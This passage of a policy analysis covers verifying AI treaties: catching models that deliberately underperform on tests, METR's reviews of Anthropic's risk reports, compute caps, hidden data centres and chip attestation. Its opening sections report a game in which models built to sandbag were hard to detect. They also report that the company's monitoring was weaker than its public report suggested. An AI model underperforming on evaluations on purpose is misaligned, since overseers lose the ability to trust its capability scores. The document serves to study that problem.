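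For the second round, the team got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. This exposed the underperforming model they had cleared and led them to drop one false accusation. But they lost confidence in their correct accusation from the first round, because they had no time to try the method on the hacking test where that model was holding back. They finished with two out of five.

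Tossing a coin for each of the five models would get two and a half right on average, and at most one right about 19% of the time. The game therefore does not show that the first-round methods are worse than guessing, but it does show that a competent team can be very confident and wrong.

Training on one correct answer was the most useful method, and it brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. In later analysis it raised the missed model's hacking score by about 35 points, which would probably have been enough to catch it. That model's real shortfall was only 13 points, so the method can exaggerate how much a model was underperforming. It is also less reliable as proof of underperformance, because models that were not underperforming can improve too, and one of them gained 10 points on science questions.

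Probes gave the right answer for one of the underperforming models, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. Reading answers and varying prompts mostly misled the team. The team found one honest model's mistakes suspicious because it expected a more capable model, but this one was in effect a copy of the small model the team used for comparison.

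The evidence comes from one team's attempts to detect underperformance in ten models, five of them in an easier trial round. All the models were much weaker than the best of 2026. People had deliberately built in the underperformance, and a model that underperforms by its own strategy might be easier or harder to catch. For a treaty, though, underperformance built in by people is the more relevant case, because the party that submits the model is the one under suspicion.

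Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any underperformance, whether or not they can detect it. Parties to an agreement could do the same with each other's models by training every model briefly on the test before recording its score. Nobody would then have to prove that a low score was deliberate. Honest parties' models would look somewhat stronger than they are, by differing amounts. Testers would also need correct answers to train on. In the game, a stronger model supplied these, but the world's most capable model has no stronger one to learn from, so people would have to write the answers.

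### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed an internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

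The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Omitting the examples could create this discrepancy even if everything Anthropic published was true. Readers who had only the public version could not know whether the missing examples would make the monitoring look stronger or weaker.

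For that review, METR had only the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic later announced, on 15 October, that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. It also provided desks and computers, and gave up any veto over METR publishing its risk analysis.

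METR's first findings from this access, published on 5 November, concern the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

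An AI treaty would make this difficulty worse, because the evaluation results would go to the competitors from whom a company wants to keep such evidence. Testers with more access to a model may be able to share less of what they find. In 1993 the IAEA could explain to the Security Council why North Korea's samples contradicted its declaration. A tester who found a similar contradiction in a company's research records might be able to report only the conclusion, and a rival government would have to decide whether to trust the tester.

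### How much access to grant

An agreement could give testers reported scores, remote access to a model, or the model's weights inside a secure facility.

| Access | False claims it could catch | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scores | Inflated scores, but only for models that outsiders can run themselves | Very few |
| Remote queries | Inflated scores, if the tester brings new questions | The tester's questions, and abilities that a rival could copy by training on the model's answers |
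| Weights in a secure facility | Inflated scores, a substituted model and some deliberate underperformance | The weights, the model's design and possibly the tester's questions |

Reported scores are the easiest to agree on but also the easiest to falsify. They would still be useful if the parties also kept complete transcripts of the tests, which an inspector could ask to see later.

Remote queries let a tester choose the questions, so a party could no longer claim an ability that its model lacks. They are much less effective against a party that wants to look less capable than it is, because the tester cannot confirm which model is answering. The tester would also have less access than the detecting team did in its first round, when the team had the weights and could examine the models' internal activity.

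A tester who has the weights can compare the file's hash with the register and, if the agreement allows it, train the model before testing it. The developer would worry that the weights might be stolen. The tester also has secrets to protect, since a government's test questions about biological weapons or hacking could reveal what it knows. If either side controlled the building and its computers, the other would have to trust it. Some proposals would instead use secure hardware that runs a confidential test and releases only the result. The parties would also have to make sure nobody kept the trained copy, which might be more likely and better able to do harm than the original.

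A sensible compromise might be to start with reported scores and remote queries for most models and reserve tests on the weights for models close to a limit. The developers of those models have the most to gain from a low score.

### Models that no tester sees

Giving outsiders more access to a model does not assure them that its owner has nothing better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, in its August report, disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders knew about Model 2 because the company chose to tell them.

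Voluntary access can extend to unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But those companies had agreed to take part, and testing the models they provided could not have ruled out a stronger one elsewhere. A government that was breaking an agreement would submit its second-best model, which could pass every test without hiding any of its abilities.

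Testers would be more likely to notice this if they also had records of computing power. They could ask to test the model from each large training run that a party declared. The party would need to explain why it could not provide a model, or why the model was much weaker than that amount of computation normally produces. The explanation may well be innocent, since some runs fail. But this check covers only runs that a party has declared or that somebody else has discovered.

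## A cap on training compute and the search for hidden data centres

Inspectors must know about a training run to test the model it produced or to check that the run stayed under a compute cap. Each party therefore has to be confident that it can find the other's chips, including undeclared ones.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

One of the most detailed proposals for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need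 written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow, and V4-Pro almost ten times. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit in mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

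The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them if necessary, although a plan in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

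A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Under a similar rule, Iraq could not have claimed credit for weapons it destroyed in secret.

If a party suspected an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Letting an inspection go ahead unless both governments objected would remove this veto. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres, which are among the most likely places for a government to hide a banned training run.

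Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like this. They suggest starting with voluntary disclosures and building up to the full treaty.

### How long a banned run would take

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. The draft treaty's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both propose 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

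At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s do about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed, which makes each chip two and a half times as fast. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days.

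At the slower speed, a violator willing to wait a year would need only about 80 H100s, costing roughly $2.5 million, to break the lowest limit. It would need 800 to break the middle limit and 80,000 to break the highest. A strict cap gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to police because inspectors must find far smaller sites. This is one reason the draft treaty controls clusters of as few as 17 chips.

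The two proposals with the highest limit also restrict how fast a developer may compute. Miotti and colleagues would allow 10¹⁹ operations a second, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would allow ten times that. At the lower speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed limit would account for much of the constraint on training.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

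Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop anyone from using known chips to break the rules, bring all new chips into monitored facilities, and find any existing chips that someone has hidden.

They consider controlling known chips solvable because, as a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut off. This is technically sound, but a data centre without power is useless to its owner, so before signing, governments would want to know how often the power might be cut.

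New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. The research group Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's advanced AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to owners, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted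 for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be hard to hide.

Analysts can often recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or other large equipment that would be unusual for a building that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

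Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The evidence for this floor is thin, because it comes mainly from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so this method's real floor could be anywhere between about 3,000 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

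Electricity records can help find hidden data centres, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also use a lot of power around the clock. Inspectors would also have to rule out many legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Twenty challenge inspections a year would cover at most 0.2% of the larger group, so they would be of little use unless intelligence had already narrowed the search.

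Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a larger site, with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover ordinary graphics cards, legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic policing.

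Scher and colleagues give about the same estimate of the smallest data centre that could be found. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. By their account, inspectors might miss a site that could break the treaty's limit within a month.

### A limit that weakens every year

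Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally good one will take

C ÷ 3ᵗ

in t years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would slip under a limit of 10²⁴ in about two years and one month. A training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years, so a site that satellites can probably find would shrink to one they probably cannot. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

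To keep a cap equally strict, the parties would have to lower it by two-thirds every year, and each cut would force inspectors to look for smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better training methods, to try to stop the progress that makes these cuts necessary. They would have American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors in some companies. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a small team working on a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, so a research ban could be even harder to verify than the cap.

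In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any agreement can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They think verification should help governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before such models become cheap enough for anyone to make. On this view, a cap gives governments time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

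A cap on training also does not limit the computation a model uses when it answers. Daley points out that models can gain new abilities from this computation without a new training run. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 at its maximum effort setting. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. That assumption is now out of date, since METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. A similar treaty signed today would probably have to monitor what people use models for, which would be more intrusive than checking for training runs.

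### Combining several kinds of check

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They class satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around both.

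If three independent layers of verification each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But real layers are not fully independent. For example, a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

More layers of verification also help only if they cover every way of cheating. Suppose a country that secretly trained a model had a 95% chance of being caught if it used a declared data centre, but a 30% chance if it used a hidden one. It would use the hidden one, so the system would be only about 30% effective. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend judging a system by its weakest part.

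Power sensors can reveal unreported work in a known data centre. If an operator declares a job that should take 20 days and the meters show 30 days at full load, inspectors can ask about the other ten. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those ten days. But a measurement error of 5% over a year at the same site could hide about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times the draft treaty's limit but less than 1% of the 10²⁷ limit.

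Random checks on the location of chips can be effective even with a small sample. If 10,000 of the million chips on a register are not where they are listed, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The checks cannot detect chips that were never registered.

Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually let governments verify rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. Ten thousand H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, so the methods would suit a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or above much better than one of 10²⁴. Much of the hardware still needs development and testing. Whistleblower and interview programmes could start sooner.

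### What inspectors might learn

Inspections that would work technically can still be politically unacceptable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that a rival can use the information against it. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions.

In their model, state A offers state B better terms if B does not arm. B can try to arm in secret, with a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the deal saves both sides in total, G what B gains by arming, and k what an attempt costs. Leaving out a discount for future periods, a deal without inspections can hold if

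(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only a fifth, it needs inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where B is vulnerable, and if A could then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, B will not let the inspectors in.

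Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq, in the period between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Britain resisted general arms inspections between the wars because it feared exposing its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman think the limits on battleships worked better because spies could check them reliably, but spies could reliably check only the number of ships, not their weight.

The nuclear test ban negotiations are a closer parallel to the argument over AI inspections. The United States maintained that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, and it wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors (The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, 1963). Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying (U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*). The United States had suggested 20 in 1960 and had come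 down to seven by February 1963 (TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*).

The two sides also misunderstood each other. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an offer of two to four inspections from the American negotiator Arthur Dean. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. The two conversations about it had taken place without an interpreter. In April 1963 the United States and Britain reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, an average of just over four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

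Daley argues that no technical expert had produced either number, and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. A simple example supports this. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors a year included ten secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. A government would still have to decide whether 53% was enough. These percentages also depend on the numbers of tremors and tests, which are guesses here, and real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors first.

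Daley expects a similar dispute over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Better monitoring might not settle the dispute, because software that can detect a banned run may also be able to infer a company's development schedule from harmless compliance data. That would give governments another reason to restrict access, which could worsen the cycle of suspicion that Daley warns about.

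To slow that cycle, Daley proposes that the parties test exactly what each monitoring method reveals besides compliance, and that they let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Joint testing could begin before governments have settled their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and AI changes too quickly to wait that long.

Speed also matters while an agreement is in force. Daley notes that discovering a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. Under the draft treaty, inspectors might wait 24 hours to enter a suspected site, but 100,000 H100s could pass the compute limit in seven hours. A challenge inspection might therefore prove that a government had cheated, but often too late to stop the training.

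### Would China cheat?

Some critics think the whole effort is pointless. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. American companies would have to obey a treaty as a matter of law, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not. They compare this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government, because the same model can write a legal brief, help with a phishing attack and design a protein. (According to a note at the end of their article, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.)

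Because of legal differences, whistleblowers and journalists are more likely to expose a violation in the United States than in China, so an agreement that relied on them would constrain the United States more. Measurements of chips and power would be fairer if both countries accepted them.

The argument about verification is weaker. It shows that a ban on harmful uses of AI would be hard to check, but a compute cap restricts training, which requires many chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold. To enforce such controls, American officials would have to know where the chips were and who was using them, which is much of what treaty inspectors would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg admit that some chips get past the current controls. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing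 restricted Nvidia chips.

China's intentions are uncertain, and the historical comparisons cannot resolve that uncertainty. But verification is meant for agreements between governments that might cheat, and Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips. In practice, verification has to be likely to detect a violation large enough to matter, and for large sites the prospects are better than Dodge and Hochberg allow.

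### How bluffing would distort the count

An exaggerated declaration can make a country with no hidden chips look as if it is cheating. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents but declares 1.25 million to get a larger quota. Inspectors find 1 million. The other 250,000 may never have existed, or they may be in a hidden data centre, where they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day. Like Iraq, the country would have to prove that it does not have what it is suspected of hiding.

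Companies could cause the same problem even if their government declares its chips truthfully. If a company has told investors that it owns 100,000 chips and inspectors find 60,000, a rival country's intelligence agency may well believe the larger figure. Sales records could show that the company never received the other 40,000, but smuggling makes those records less convincing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

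Concealment does more lasting damage. If the same country declares 950,000 chips, inspectors will find every one of them where the register says it is, so random checks will turn up nothing. Tracking new chips will not reveal old ones, and a global inventory would not expose the hidden 50,000 if about a million chips were unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors can control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. A country that gets a false figure past that first search could therefore keep its advantage until the chips wear out or become obsolete.

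Inspectors also have to interpret a shortfall without knowing whether the total was inflated or some chips are hidden. Inspectors who have seen many inflated figures may dismiss missing chips as another exaggeration, while those who have just found a secret stock may treat a clerical error as evidence of a second one.

The parties could reduce both risks by allowing a few months for penalty-free corrections before any quota depended on the figures. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, including broken ones, which would give people a reason to come forward with chips that the first count had missed. The correction period would fail if other governments treated each correction as proof of bad faith, as UN inspectors treated Iraq's corrections in 1995.

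## Chips that report on their own use

Inspectors who have found a party's chips still need to know what the chips are doing, which they cannot learn from looking at the building or from a register of model hashes. With attestation, the chip itself provides some of this information in a signed report about its identity, software or activity.

### How attestation works

The chip needs a private key and a public key, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

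1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, signed with a key of its own, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it calculates a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge.
4. The chip signs the random number and the measurement together and sends them back.
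5. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old reply, since last week's recording would contain last week's number.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that Nvidia's H100 already has most of these parts. Nvidia designed them for companies that share or rent computers, and serving those companies is an easier problem than checking on a hostile government.

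A valid reply shows that something holding the chip's private key answered after the verifier asked, and that the chip reported loading the approved software. If the measurement includes a model's weights, the verifier can also check that measurement against the register. But the reply does not show how long the chip worked, who was using it or what it did earlier, and the same approved training program could carry out a small, permitted run or a huge, banned one.

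The H100 has counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat, because Nvidia meant them for finding faults and software can access them. A tamper-resistant counter would need a new chip design. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. Even if work began at once, most of the world's chips would lack one until the 2030s.

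### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is within

100 × t kilometres

of the server that sent the challenge. A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 kilometres. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they cannot make it seem nearer. (Radio signals through air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres.)

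This is precise enough for many export controls. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A treaty would often need more precision. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, and could contain both a declared data centre and a secret one. Using several servers narrows the area to the overlap of their circles, but probably not to a single building.

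The check also fails if someone extracts the private key, because they could then fake the chip's location. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security problem.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. The software estimates where chips are by combining signal delays with data about the chips, which a program on the customer's servers collects, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software had been optional since Nvidia introduced it in 2025. It covered more than 100,000 chips, probably about 1%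 or less of the world's advanced AI chips, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million.

Regular reports could reveal that chips have gone missing after an inspection, which is when smugglers reportedly moved the chips that went to DeepSeek. But a chip that stops reporting may just be broken. If 2% of those 100,000 chips were out of service at any time, 2,000 chips would not be reporting, almost as many as DeepSeek declared for training V3.

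Confirming a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. A location check on those chips would have matched the export records.

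The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The Commerce Department would choose from options including site inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill specifies "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a fair point, since an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

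The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source. His account became easier to believe less than three weeks later, when Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some customers. Treaty negotiators would have a similar difficulty, because the companies that know best which checks are possible would also have to pay for them.

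In November, Congress was considering adding the bill and two others on AI chips to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

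Neither the bill nor Nvidia's new requirement would give China any information about chips inside the United States. An agreement between the two countries would need to let each check the other.

### Measurements that do not depend on the chip

Inspectors can also attach their own equipment to the machines, such as a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. Chips in different servers that are training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, while chips used to answer questions mostly send out text, which is far less data.

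Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow the group only a slow connection to the outside. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes. A connection of one megabyte a second could carry the model's answers to many users, but would take 23 days to send those corrections once.

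The limit is less effective for smaller models. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, using methods that need less communication. Sending a full set of corrections for a model that size would take under six hours on the same slow connection. With no outside connection, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. This method therefore suits a high compute cap better than a very strict one.

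Power meters show roughly how heavily the machines are being used. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Classifiers that combine power use with network traffic and chip activity have identified training correctly 95% of the time, which leaves about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. Nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against operators trying to fool them.

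Recomputation checks the work itself. The operator records the code, data and checkpoints for each job, and an inspector reruns a randomly chosen stretch and compares the results. Two correct runs can differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to allow a small margin. A tap makes the check much stronger because the inspector can compare the rerun with data that actually left the machine. Without a tap, the operator could hand over genuine records of work that the chips in question never did.

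The inspector then adds up the chip-hours that the verified work explains. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, and a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million available in 30 days. To rule out a run of that size, the inspector would have to account for more than 90% of those hours. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to account for less than 3%. But unexplained hours add up, and over a full year the share to be accounted for under the higher limit rises to about 92%.

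The parties would also need somewhere to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust to keep the code and data secret, and admit that this is "a tall order".

### Two pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's recorded answers against a rerun while allowing for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a machine's memory has been wiped. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims such a system might check, including that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones.

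The same post describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so the results should be more credible than those of a company testing its own product.

The post describes how the firms set up the pilots but doesn't report how well the equipment performed. A rack also holds at most a few dozen such chips, while a large training run uses thousands, so success at this scale would only be a first step.

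### What is ready and what is only a design

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Site inspections; rough power monitoring; recognising training when the operator cooperates |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Location checks by software; chip registries; attestation built on existing commercial features |
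| Needs research | Attestation that can withstand a state; tamper-resistant operation counters; proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them |

These ratings date from April 2026. One researcher assigned them from published work, without testing any of the equipment. Location software has since become compulsory for some of Nvidia's customers, but making it withstand tampering by a state is still a research problem.

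Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the technical methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful about an agreement in the meantime, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without these methods. A government that refused such access would have to wait for the methods to be developed.

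### When a government owns the building

A company that wants to avoid a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which manufacturers can often fix. A government checking on a rival has a harder problem, because the rival controls the building, the staff and the wiring, and can study its own chips for as long as it likes. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated commercial attestation. Ansari notes that designers of such systems generally do not try to protect them against sophisticated physical attacks.

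Ansari argues that treaty hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors use seals the same way, since a state can break a seal but cannot easily hide the break. Some designs put a security processor in an enclosure that erases the processor's secrets if anyone opens it. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips, or cut some open.

Ansari also thinks that altering thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state. That is less reassuring if the limit is low, because 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a determined government might consider altering 1,000 chips worth the effort.

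Guards and cameras could prevent either side from being alone with the chips. Governments would accept these measures, like other inspections, most easily at large sites that do no military work.

Inspectors can use their own meters and taps to check the chips' reports. If the chips report that they were idle while the power meter shows them running at full load, at least one of the two is wrong. Similarly, the plutonium and the waste at Yongbyon did not match. The owner could also interfere with the inspectors' equipment, but would then have to make several kinds of false measurements agree.

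| Method | What it can show | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software a chip loaded | The chip's private key and its manufacturer |
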